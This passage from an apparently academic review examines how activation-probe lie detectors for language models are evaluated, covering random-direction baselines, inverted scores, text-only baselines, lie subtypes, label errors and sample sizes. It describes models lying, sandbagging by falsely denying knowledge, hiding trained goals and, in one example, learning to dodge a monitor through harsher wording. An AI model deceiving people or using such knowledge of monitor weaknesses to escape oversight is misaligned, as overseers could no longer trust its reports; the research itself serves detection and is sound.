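Most of the detectors are persona directions. The researchers have the model play deceptive and honest characters, average its activations for each character, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The published contrast, which follows a method by Mahadik and Skapars, uses eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. None of the deceptive characters lies by claiming ignorance, so Al Zami and colleagues added four who do, along with six honest characters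 who truthfully say whether they know something. The knowledge-denial contrast uses only these ten, and the extended contrast uses all 25.

The knowledge direction is computed, without any characters, from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Since the replies are the same for both sets of questions, their wording can't produce the difference.

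The next table gives the AUROCs at each model's middle layer. The fourth column shows the score that only 2.5% of randomly chosen directions exceed. For Gemma, the first slice contains replies with the same opening sentence.

| Model and slice | Lies | Honest denials | Random directions (upper edge) | Published contrast | Knowledge-denial contrast | Extended contrast | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
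| Llama, identical text | 78 | 112 | 0.733 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Llama, all denials | 125 | 135 | 0.726 | 0.649 | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Mistral, identical text | 494 | 729 | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Mistral, all denials | 677 | 1,020 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.571 | 0.701 | 0.835 |
| Qwen, identical text | 435 | 128 | 0.584 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| Qwen, all denials | 571 | 164 | 0.580 | 0.498 | 0.569 | 0.547 | 0.613 |
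| Gemma, same opening | 34 | 85 | 0.622 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.585 |
| Gemma, all denials | 35 | 100 | 0.637 | 0.583 | 0.418 | 0.434 | 0.378 |

On Llama, the extended contrast falls from 0.912 on the whole set to 0.721 on identical replies, and the knowledge-denial contrast falls from 0.919 to 0.712. Neither beats the best random directions. The published contrast on Mistral is the only persona direction on any model that clearly beats them.

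The knowledge direction does better, leading clearly on Mistral and on Llama's identical replies, and narrowly on Qwen. It fails on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. Even on Llama's identical replies, the 95% interval for its score is 0.728 to 0.852, so the lower end falls just inside the range of scores for random directions.

An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs scores 0.779 on Llama's identical replies, about the same as the knowledge direction, but only 0.593 on all denials. The larger slice includes every pair from the smaller one, so subtraction gives the probe's score on the rest. It ranks 0.779 × 8,736 ≈ 6,805 of the identical pairs correctly and 0.593 × 16,875 ≈ 10,007 of all the pairs. It therefore ranks about 3,202 of the other 8,139 correctly, an AUROC of 0.39. This means the probe tends to rank the two replies the wrong way round when at least one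 is phrased differently. Small differences in phrasing apparently outweigh whatever it detects when the wording is the same.

### What random directions score

An AUROC of 0.72 would normally count as better than chance. To check this, Al Zami and colleagues scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions in activation space. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs form the random band. A detector that scores inside the band may still carry information about lying, but its score is not evidence of that, because a random direction could easily have scored as well.

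On the full Llama set, the band at layer 40 reaches 0.926, probably because activations vary far more along some directions than others. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation and denials lie at one end of it, almost any random direction will rank the replies by whether they are denials, or in exactly the reverse order, and score about 0.92 or 0.08.

The band is also wide when the replies are identical. If the activations were unrelated to the labels, its upper edge would be roughly 0.58 for Llama's 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and 0.53 for Mistral's larger slice. The actual edges are 0.733 and 0.755. The lies and honest denials in these slices must therefore differ in something other than the reply text, and many directions pick up that difference. On Qwen and Gemma, the edges are close to what unrelated labels would give.

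When random directions score across a wide band, a probe's high score can be meaningless. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested a probe on claims that a model had extracted from biographies containing an altered year. The model had restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. In the last layer, the middle 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. Many of the probe's high scores fell inside the bands for their layers, and so did scores of 0.22 and 0.18, which would have counted as significantly worse than chance under a standard confidence interval. The probe's best score, 0.98, beat random directions drawn evenly from all directions. But after correction for testing 21 layers, it did not beat random directions drawn to follow the variation in the claims' activations.

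On other test sets, random directions score within a narrow band. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that their scores stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models when separating MASK prompts from ordinary conversations. Because the width of the band varies between test sets, researchers have to compute it separately for each subtype and layer.

A stricter comparison puts meaningless input through the same procedure that produced the detector. Al Zami and colleagues built contrasts from randomly chosen characters, and 2.5% of these scored above 0.938 on the whole Llama set. The extended contrast's score of 0.912 is also below that threshold. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran a similar test on probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël rebuilt the directions after randomly swapping the labels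 within each training pair. The rebuilt directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, which measure how far the AUROC at the best layer is from 0.5.

### Why an inversion is worth reporting

Some detectors have AUROCs far below 0.5 on the same Llama set. At layer 20, the benchmark's Mean Probe scores 0.12 and the published contrast scores 0.148. With 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies, the sampling error is about 0.02, which is too small to explain scores this low.

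Given the counts of denials, a detector that ranked every denial above every other reply would score between 0.839 and 0.993, and one that ranked every denial below every other reply would score between 0.007 and 0.161, depending on the order within each group. Both inverted scores fall in the second range, so these detectors may respond to the same wording as the high-scoring ones, but in the opposite direction. This is plausible for the published contrast, because its deceptive characters control what they disclose and don't claim ignorance.

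The sycophancy persona direction provides stronger evidence. It contrasts flatterers with blunt critics and includes no deceptive characters. It scores 0.043 at layer 20, so it would score 0.957 if reversed, higher than any persona direction designed to detect deception.

The score also depends on the layer. The researchers' own instruction-pair probe scores 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. It separates most lies from honest replies at both layers but ranks them in opposite orders, which the average of 0.52 would hide.

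A developer needs to know about an inversion because it predicts what a monitor would do. On this set, the Mean Probe would flag most honest claims of knowledge before the false denials. Reversing its output would raise the AUROC here to 0.88 but lower it on the convincing game from 1.00 to 0. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, found the same problem in detectors of unusual images. They treated each of ten image categories in turn as the anomaly, and detectors working from raw pixels ranked the anomalies as more normal than the normal images in 43% of cases.

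A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so if the upper edge of the band at layer 40 is 0.926, the lower edge should be near 0.07. If the band at layer 20 is similarly wide, an arbitrary direction could also score 0.12. An inversion therefore doesn't show that the model represents a lie in reverse, the interpretation Moustafa and colleagues gave theirs on this kind of lie.

### Good rankings that catch few lies

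The probe from the first section has an AUROC of 0.936 but flags none of the 139 lies. It does no better at layer 36, where its AUROC is 0.967. At layer 40, the extended and knowledge-denial contrasts have almost the same AUROC (0.912 and 0.919), but their balanced accuracies at that threshold are 0.500 and 0.910. The extended contrast does no better than a probe that flags nothing, and the knowledge-denial contrast is the detector that flags 95% of honest denials.

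The false positive rate doesn't stay at 1% on the test sets either. Across Llama's five sets, the same threshold flags an average of 3% of honest replies with the extended contrast and 23% with the knowledge direction.

Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each dataset, using its own honest replies. This removes the mismatch, but a developer could do the same only with labelled honest replies from the right setting. The table shows the highest average share of lies that any of six detectors caught. The detectors include an ordinary probe, two persona contrasts, the knowledge direction and combinations of these.

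| Model | Most lies caught, 1% of honest replies flagged | Most lies caught, 10% of honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma | 43% | 78% |
| Mistral | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen | 3% | 17% |

No detector caught half of the lies on any model at the stricter setting.

A strict threshold also exposes detectors that only recognise wording. Suppose a detector ranks all the denials in the Llama set first, in random order. A threshold that flags 1% of the honest replies allows 20 false alarms, all of them honest denials. Because the order is random, a detector that flags 20 of the 135 honest denials will flag about the same share of the 125 false ones, or 18.5. It therefore catches 13% of all the lies in the set, even though its AUROC is about 0.92.

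### Text-only baselines

The detector that looks for denials is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words and ignores the model's activations. A more common version counts the words and short phrases in each reply, often gives more weight to rarer ones, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. If a text-only baseline scores nearly as well as the probe, the probe's score is little evidence that it detects anything beyond the text.

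The strength of the baseline varies by subtype and by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives separate baselines for sycophancy about facts and about opinions:

| Model | Factual sycophancy, text only | Opinion sycophancy, text only | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.01–0.03 |

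A probe that scored 0.98 on factual sycophancy in Gemma would beat a word-counting baseline by only 0.01. The same score on a subtype with a baseline of 0.60 would be much stronger evidence that the probe detects more than wording, so a single baseline for the whole test set isn't enough.

For some concepts, wording alone does not account for a probe's score. *The Point of No Return* (2026) predicts when a model commits to deceiving during its reasoning. Its text-only baselines were close to chance, while classifiers that used activations did better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probe clearly outperformed word counts. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.83 from text and 0.97 from activations. The text score is lower because counting words misses the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

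A strong baseline doesn't prove that a probe relies on the words, since both could be right for different reasons. The comparison can also be unfair. Noël's word-count classifier scored 0.993 on the data used to test for evaluation awareness, but unlike the probes, it had been trained on labelled examples from the same data.

Changing the text gives more direct evidence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests with at least 98% accuracy on familiar data, where most of the word-count classifiers they tested exceeded 95%. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these harmless requests correctly. Accuracy rose to 83–100% when the researchers paraphrased a sample of them, so the probes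 had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests.

### Fixing the question as well as the reply

On the identical-text slice, a baseline that uses only the text of the replies must score exactly 0.5. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the activations during a reply also reflect the question before it. If Llama can answer more of the questions about hazardous biology than about hacking, its false denials will mostly follow biology questions. A direction that tracks the topic could then separate false denials from honest ones without detecting whether Llama can answer the question. That could also explain why random directions do so well on these slices.

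The knowledge direction's score could come from wording, because a text classifier can distinguish its answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones with 95% accuracy, or 86% in a second set where the questions are more closely matched. Nobody can answer the unanswerable questions, whereas the benchmark's honest denials concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with the direction tracking the model's knowledge but don't establish it.

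Using the same question for both answers doesn't rule out a wording effect if the rest of the prompt differs. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) paired a lie and an honest answer to each question, and probes trained on geography scored 1.0 on science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play instructions, while every honest answer followed a direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

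One way to hold all the text constant is to change the model. *Telling FIBS* used two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie from one model and true from the other, so nothing in the transcript can separate them. With the models' written reasoning removed, the paper's probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false positives. However, the two models have different weights, so a probe might pick up a difference unrelated to lying. A companion test used one model and compared transcripts about its real hidden goal with transcripts about other goals, reaching an AUROC of 0.997. This rules out a difference between models, but the text varies again.

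Al Zami and colleagues have the original model read a fine-tuned model's transcripts. If a detector works equally well on the original model's activations, it is responding to something in the text. On Llama's gender-secret set, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model, just above the top of the random band (0.824), and 0.629 in the original. On one soft-trigger set, it scored 0.943 in the fine-tuned model and 0.937 in the original, so that set can't show whether the direction detects lying. The gender-secret result did not replicate on Mistral, where the direction scored 0.440 in the fine-tuned model.

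## Which subtypes should be reported, and how reliable are their labels?

Before running a probe, researchers choose which subtypes of deception to report and which replies to count under each. Changing either choice can change the table of results as much as changing the probe would.

### Five ways to classify one lie

In Luikham's prompt about factory safety logs, reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury on the press, and it did. The model might answer, "No, nobody was hurt."

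| Scheme | Typical categories | This lie |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fabrication, omission, exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Object of the belief | The world, the model itself, the user | An event in the world |
| Reason for lying | An instruction, a harmful request, outside pressure | Pressure to avoid fines |
| Elicitation | Instructed, spontaneous | Spontaneous |
| Level | Passive, conditioned, tactical | Unknown |

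If the model had answered, "The press stopped once today and is running again," only the form row would change, to omission. If the system prompt had told the model to fabricate, the same reply would have a different reason and elicitation.

Luikham and the DolusChat dataset divide lies by form. Moustafa and colleagues describe Liars' Bench as dividing them by the model's reason for lying and the object of its belief. Many lists, including the one in the first section, mix these schemes. Omission is a form, sycophancy is closer to a reason, and denial of knowledge is partly defined by its object. A model that falsely claims during a capability test not to know an answer is therefore sandbagging, denying knowledge and stating a falsehood at once. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge model to choose exactly one type, and they defined sandbagging to include any false denial of knowledge.

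*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several schemes, crossing seven objects with three forms: fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading someone with true statements). For five of the objects, it also separates deception that serves a goal from deception that is a side effect of training. This gives 5 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 36 categories, or 108 if each can be aimed at users, evaluators or developers. A test set of 1,000 lies spread evenly over 108 categories would have about nine in each, so researchers have to choose which distinctions matter for their purpose.

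Existing data also limits which subtypes can be reported. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Omission is harder to test because someone has to decide what the model should have said.

### The same scores under three schemes

The choice of subtype scheme can hide a probe's failure. The next table shows three ways to group the four AUROCs of Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe at the deeper layer, with the equal-weight mean of each group.

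| Scheme | Row | Test sets | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model itself | Convincing game (0.84), knowledge report (0.13) | 0.49 |
| | The user | Gender secret | 0.56 |
| | The world | Harm-pressure choice | 0.31 |
| Reason | Instruction to persuade | Convincing game | 0.84 |
| | Training to keep a secret | Gender secret | 0.56 |
| | Harmful request | Harm-pressure choice (0.31), knowledge report (0.13) | 0.22 |
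| Form | False answer | Convincing game (0.84), harm-pressure choice (0.31) | 0.58 |
| | Denial of knowledge | Gender secret (0.56), knowledge report (0.13) | 0.35 |

Dividing the results by reason shows that the probe is badly inverted on lies told in response to harmful requests. Dividing them by object hides this, because it combines the probe's best and worst results in one row that looks like random guessing.

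### Reflexive and strategic deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the level of deception is crucial and very hard to establish. They adapt three levels from research on animals:

- Passive: a stick insect can't stop misleading predators.
- Conditioned: an opossum plays dead when threatened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably similar.
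- Tactical: a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

Only the tactical level is strategic deception. To distinguish it from a conditioned response, researchers have to change what the listener knows and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it has probably learned a habit rather than trying to change the owner's mind. Researchers could test the factory model in a similar way by telling it that the user has already read the incident report. If the model still denies the injury, it may be reacting to the mention of fines.

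Smith and colleagues give a harder example, a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The summaries would look the same whether it was planning to get around the monitor or had picked up a habit of harsher wording.

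Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that reflexive and strategic deception have much in common inside a model. A detector might catch every strategic lie and miss the reflexive ones, or the reverse. If a test set contains mostly reflexive lies, a high score may therefore be no evidence that the detector catches strategic deception. Readers can ask for a result on omissions if a paper leaves it out, but they can't get one on strategic deception if nobody knows which replies are strategic.

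A developer may still care about reflexive deception. Shi and colleagues point out that lawyers have faced court sanctions for submitting invented citations, and those citations do harm whether or not the model had a plan. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because developers can measure behaviors like sycophancy and train them away, but a strategic model might work against the measurements.

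### Role-play and changed beliefs

Some replies labelled as lies may not be deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. It may have treated the prompt as an acting exercise, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

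Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts were likely to appear in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. This is weak evidence about whether the models treat the prompts as implausible when they answer normally, since the question itself may have made them more likely to judge a prompt implausible.

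A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept that identity until they gave it strong evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", it dropped the identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. Most deception labels rely on the assumption that a belief measured under one prompt carries over to another.

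The same test can also work differently on different models. In an early version of harm-pressure choice, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan. Under the benchmark's rule this counts as a lie, even though the model made little attempt to hide its intent.

### Workarounds and their limits

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think all five are useful but that none is enough.

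| Workaround | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes are false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts |
| Label replies from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
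| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers get more lies and know which belief they tried to instil | The lies may be reflexes, and the training may fail to instil the belief |
| Study models doing realistic tasks | Actions can reveal beliefs | There are more possible explanations for each action, and current models may not deceive strategically in these tasks |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones | This kind of generalisation has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can check without examples of strategic deception |

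Detecting known falsehoods also misses cases where a model misleads without stating any. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions, which might force it to lie outright. Labels from written reasoning can make a poor detector look good. If every labelled lie comes with a written plan to deceive, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the language of planning.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual replies. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has a lie detector. If that player wins much more than half the games, the detector is useful. But the win rate covers every kind of lie in the game, so it can't show how well the detector works on each subtype.

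Researchers can still report form, object, reason and elicitation for each lie. "Unknown" is the accurate entry for level unless they have tested how the lie changes with the listener's beliefs.

### How often labels change

Even the basic label, lie or honest, can be unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies automatically, for example by checking whether a model changed its answer to match the user's. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers and other details of each test, and changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, which its instructions define as a model defending its own earlier output against the evidence.

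The judge can also be wrong, so these figures are not error rates. When two labellers disagree about whether a reply is a lie, exactly one is wrong. The error rates of the old and new labels must therefore add up to at least 25%, so at least one set is wrong at least 12.5% of the time. For self-sycophancy, at least one set is wrong at least 23% of the time.

Much of the error in the sycophancy labels came from chance. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, and the automatic rule counted every change towards the user's view as a lie. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 50 move towards the user's view by chance and 30 because of what the user said. The rule labels all 80 as lies, so 50 of the labels are wrong. Researchers could estimate the number of chance changes by counting how many answers move away from the user's view, but they still wouldn't know which replies to relabel.

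The human check on the judge was small. Hopkins and colleagues compared five judge models with one person's labels on 5 to 10 transcripts in each of seven categories. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 agreed with the person on 53 of 65 transcripts and GPT-4o on 51, so a difference of two transcripts decided the choice of judge. The seven categories did not include self-sycophancy.

Using a model as the judge also affects comparisons with probes. Smith and colleagues point out that if the judge's verdicts are the labels, the judge is 100% accurate by definition. No probe can then appear to catch a lie that the judge missed.

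Labels for the type of lie can be less reliable than labels for lying. Luikham compared GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings with a person's on 120 replies, and they agreed on 85% of the replies for fabrication and 82% for omission. The model missed only one reply that the person considered deceptive. But in nine cases it failed to mark an omission the person had marked, mostly because the reply also contained a fabrication and the model treated the two as mutually exclusive. In other cases it marked an omission because the reply left out a detail the user didn't need.

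Luikham also dropped replies in which two forms of deception tied for the highest rating. The probe results by form therefore apply to fairly pure fabrications and omissions, but real lies may well combine the two.

### What label errors do to a row

In the earlier MASK example, lies mislabelled as honest pulled an AUROC towards 0.5. Random errors in both classes do the same, and the combined effect is easy to calculate. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a standard model of label errors, in which each labelled class is a mixture of the two true classes. Let α be the share of labelled lies that are really honest, β the share of labelled honest replies that are really lies, and *A* the true AUROC. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class. A pair of one labelled lie and one labelled honest reply can then be of three kinds:

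- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability αβ, and the ranking looks correct with probability 1 − *A*.
- One label is wrong, so both replies are really of the same class, and the ranking looks correct half the time.

Adding these up gives:

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (*A* − ½)

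| Wrong labels in each class | Measured AUROC if the true value is 1 | If it is 0.95 | If it is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.230 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.275 |
| 23% | 0.770 | 0.743 | 0.338 |
| 46% | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.476 |

A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 on two subtypes would score about 0.74 on one with 23% of the labels wrong in each class, and 0.905 on the other if it were better labelled. A reader comparing these scores would wrongly think the probe was weaker on the first subtype. Label errors also make a real inversion look milder, as the last column shows.

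Comparing two probes on the same row is safer. The same α and β apply to both, so the probe with the higher true AUROC also has the higher measured AUROC, apart from sampling error. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), Menon and colleagues proved in 2015 that the classifier that maximises AUROC on labels with errors of this kind also maximises it on clean labels.

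Labelling errors lower recall at a strict threshold much more than they lower AUROC. Suppose a probe scores every lie above every honest reply, but 5% of the replies labelled honest are really lies. A threshold that flags 1% of the "honest" replies then flags only the highest-scoring fifth of those mislabelled lies. The probe's recall on lies is therefore about 20%, although its measured AUROC is 0.975.

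Real label errors are probably not random. If the same flawed rule produced the training and test labels, a probe can learn that rule and score higher because of the errors. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors scored 0.95 on familiar lies. If the label errors were random, that score would require α + β to be at most 0.10. The final labels may have been that accurate, or the detectors may have learned some of the labeling mistakes.

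When the labeller recognises a lie but assigns it to the wrong subtype, the mistake can distort the AUROC of a rare subtype. In the earlier invented test set, the 900 fabrications had an AUROC of 0.98 and the 60 omissions had 0.55. If the labeller puts just 2% of the fabrications in the omission row, that row gains 18 replies and its AUROC rises to (60 × 0.55 + 18 × 0.98) / 78 = 0.65. Those 18 replies make up 23% of the omission row, though losing them hardly affects the fabrication row.

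### Human categories or the model's own

Natarajan and colleagues' results raise the question of whether people should define subtypes. They ran their sixteen specialised probes on all ten test sets and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together. This produced four groups, one containing a single probe.

| Probes in the group | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
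| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | – |

Seven control probes, trained on harmless contrasts such as joking or protecting privacy, formed a separate group. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the deception probes detect something meaningful, and suggest that the sixteen types reflect fewer than sixteen directions in the model.

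The groups don't match the usual division by form. Concealment and partial truth both involve leaving things out, but they are grouped with the overt lie, while evasion is grouped with exaggeration. Forgery and counterfeit are in different groups, although their deceptive prompts are similar. One asks the model to fabricate "details or evidence", and the other asks for "fake sources or evidence".

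That last split could mean that the model makes a distinction people would miss, or that the probes are sensitive to small differences in prompts, which would fit the finding that prompts account for most of the variation in performance. The correlations also combine ten test sets, so two probes may correlate because both give high scores to everything in MASK, even if they flag different MASK replies as lies. The controls correlate with each other at 0.47 to 0.84, so an average of 0.53 is weak evidence of a shared kind of deception.

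An experiment on synthetic data by Natarajan and colleagues gives the human categories some support. They generated a test set for each of the sixteen types, and the matching probe ranked in the top three on eight of the sets, compared with about three expected by chance. But many probes did well on several sets, including those for evasion, hoax and forgery, so separate rows for those types might add little.

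Human categories are the better choice for the published table. A company knows whether it is worried about hidden safety incidents or invented sources, but it can't say how many of its risks belong to the second group above. Groups based on activations may also change with the next model, which would make results hard to compare over time. And if probe scores define the subtypes, using those subtypes to evaluate the probes is partly circular.

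The model's groupings are still useful for checking the human ones. If two human categories get nearly the same results from every probe, researchers can merge them with little loss of information. If scores within one category form two clear clusters, that category should probably be split into two rows. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own lie categories did, so it may also be worth adding a column for conversation format.

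### Preventing a flattering choice of subtypes

If there is no single correct division, researchers can choose one that makes their probe look good. Four test sets can be grouped in 15 ways, seven in 877 and ten in 115,975. Moustafa and colleagues' four scores, for example, could be reported as "lies about the model itself" (0.49) and "lies about other things" (0.44). Both labels are accurate and the division seems sensible, but it reduces scores ranging from 0.13 to 0.84 to two that look like guessing. Someone who tried several groupings and kept the tidiest could produce such a table without meaning to mislead.

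Researchers can prevent most of this by fixing the subtypes before they test the probe. They would write down the definition of each subtype, who or what assigns the labels, how to handle a reply that fits two subtypes, and the minimum number of examples for each row. If they notice an unexpected pattern later, they can report it separately and say that they found it after seeing the scores. Shi and colleagues ask designers of new benchmarks to do part of this by stating which objects, forms and audiences their tests cover.

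Subtypes fixed in advance can still be poor ones, so researchers should also publish a file with one line per reply, giving the probe's score, each labeller's label and the reply's category under each scheme. Anyone could then regroup the replies, apply a different threshold or recalculate the results after correcting the labels. Published AUROCs aren't enough for this, because averaging them, as in the table of three schemes above, leaves out the comparisons between lies from one set and honest replies from another.

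For replies about subjects such as bioweapons, researchers could publish scores and labels without the text. Others could still regroup the results but not check the labels. Hopkins and colleagues have released their datasets, so others can relabel the transcripts.

Publishing every score also lets critics search for the grouping that makes a probe look worst. Seven test sets can be grouped in 877 ways, and some of these will make almost any probe look bad by chance. A critic who regroups the results should explain why the new grouping makes sense and, if possible, test it on new examples.

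## How many examples does each subtype need?

The main statistical objection to reporting results by subtype is that splitting a test set leaves fewer examples in each group, and scores from small groups are noisy. How much this matters depends on the claim. Forty examples of one kind of lie can be enough to show that a probe misses most lies of that kind, but they are too few to tell a recall of 80% from one of 90%.

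### Recall

If a probe catches 18 of 20 omissions, its measured recall is 90%. Its true recall, the share of similar omissions it would catch given an unlimited supply, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time.

The textbook method takes the measured share *p* and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. For 18 of 20 this gives 0.77 to 1.03, although recall can't exceed 1. For 20 of 20 the interval has no width at all, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tried the method on simulated benchmarks, and its 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 examples. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

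(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97 for 18 correct out of 20, and from 0.88 to 0.92 for 900 out of 1,000. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1.

The next table applies the formula to the invented test set from the first section, where the pooled recall was 82%.

| Subtype (invented figures) | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
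|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 810 of 900 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Omission | 12 of 60 | 20% | 12–32% |
| Denial of knowledge | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1–17% |

The two small rows are noisy, but both intervals are far below 82%. Leaving these rows out because they are small would hide failures that the data clearly show.

Small differences between subtypes take many more examples to detect than large ones. Suppose a lie-detection probe's true recall is 85% on one subtype and 75% on another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 250 lies of each subtype. If recall on the second subtype is 65%, they need about 70 of each, and if it is 35%, they need about a dozen.

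Comparing two probes on the same lies takes fewer examples than comparing them on separate sets, because a lie that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each example. Suppose one probe catches 42 of 50 lies and another catches 34. If each probe had its own 50 lies, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 32 percentage points. If they shared the same 50, and both caught 33, only the first caught another nine and only the second caught another one, the interval would narrow to 4 to 28 points, which excludes zero. Both intervals use the normal approximation, which is rough with only 50 lies.

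### AUROC

The uncertainty in an AUROC depends on the number of honest replies as well as the number of lies. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. With *n*₁ lies, *n*₀ honest replies and an AUROC of *A*:

standard error = √([*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀))

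*Q*₁ is the probability that two random lies both outscore one random honest reply, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random lie outscores two random honest replies. Researchers who have only the AUROC, *A*, can approximate them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated brain scans from 51 patients with an abnormality and 58 without. The AUROC was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032.

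Here are the results for an AUROC of 0.80:

| Lies | Honest replies | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.63–0.91 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.66–0.89 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.70–0.87 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.75–0.84 |

Adding 1,980 honest replies to the first row barely improves the estimate's precision, because there are still only 20 lies. *Resolving power* (2023) also shows that the standard error rises steeply as positives become rarer.

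The intervals in the table are lopsided because they use the logit, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), instead of *A* ± 1.96 standard errors. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) uses the logit because earlier work found that the symmetric intervals miss the true value too often in small samples. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) reports that Hanley and McNeil's method partly underestimates the variance, and that the formula above assumes there are no ties. The true uncertainty may therefore be a little larger than the table shows.

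Some published rows are this small. Natarajan and colleagues report 22 lies and 878 honest replies in their harm-pressure choice set. The baseline's AUROC averages 0.72 across five sets, including this one. If its AUROC on this set is also 0.72, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.83.

None of these intervals allow for wrong labels, or for differences between the test set and the lies a model tells in use.

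### Confirming a low false positive rate

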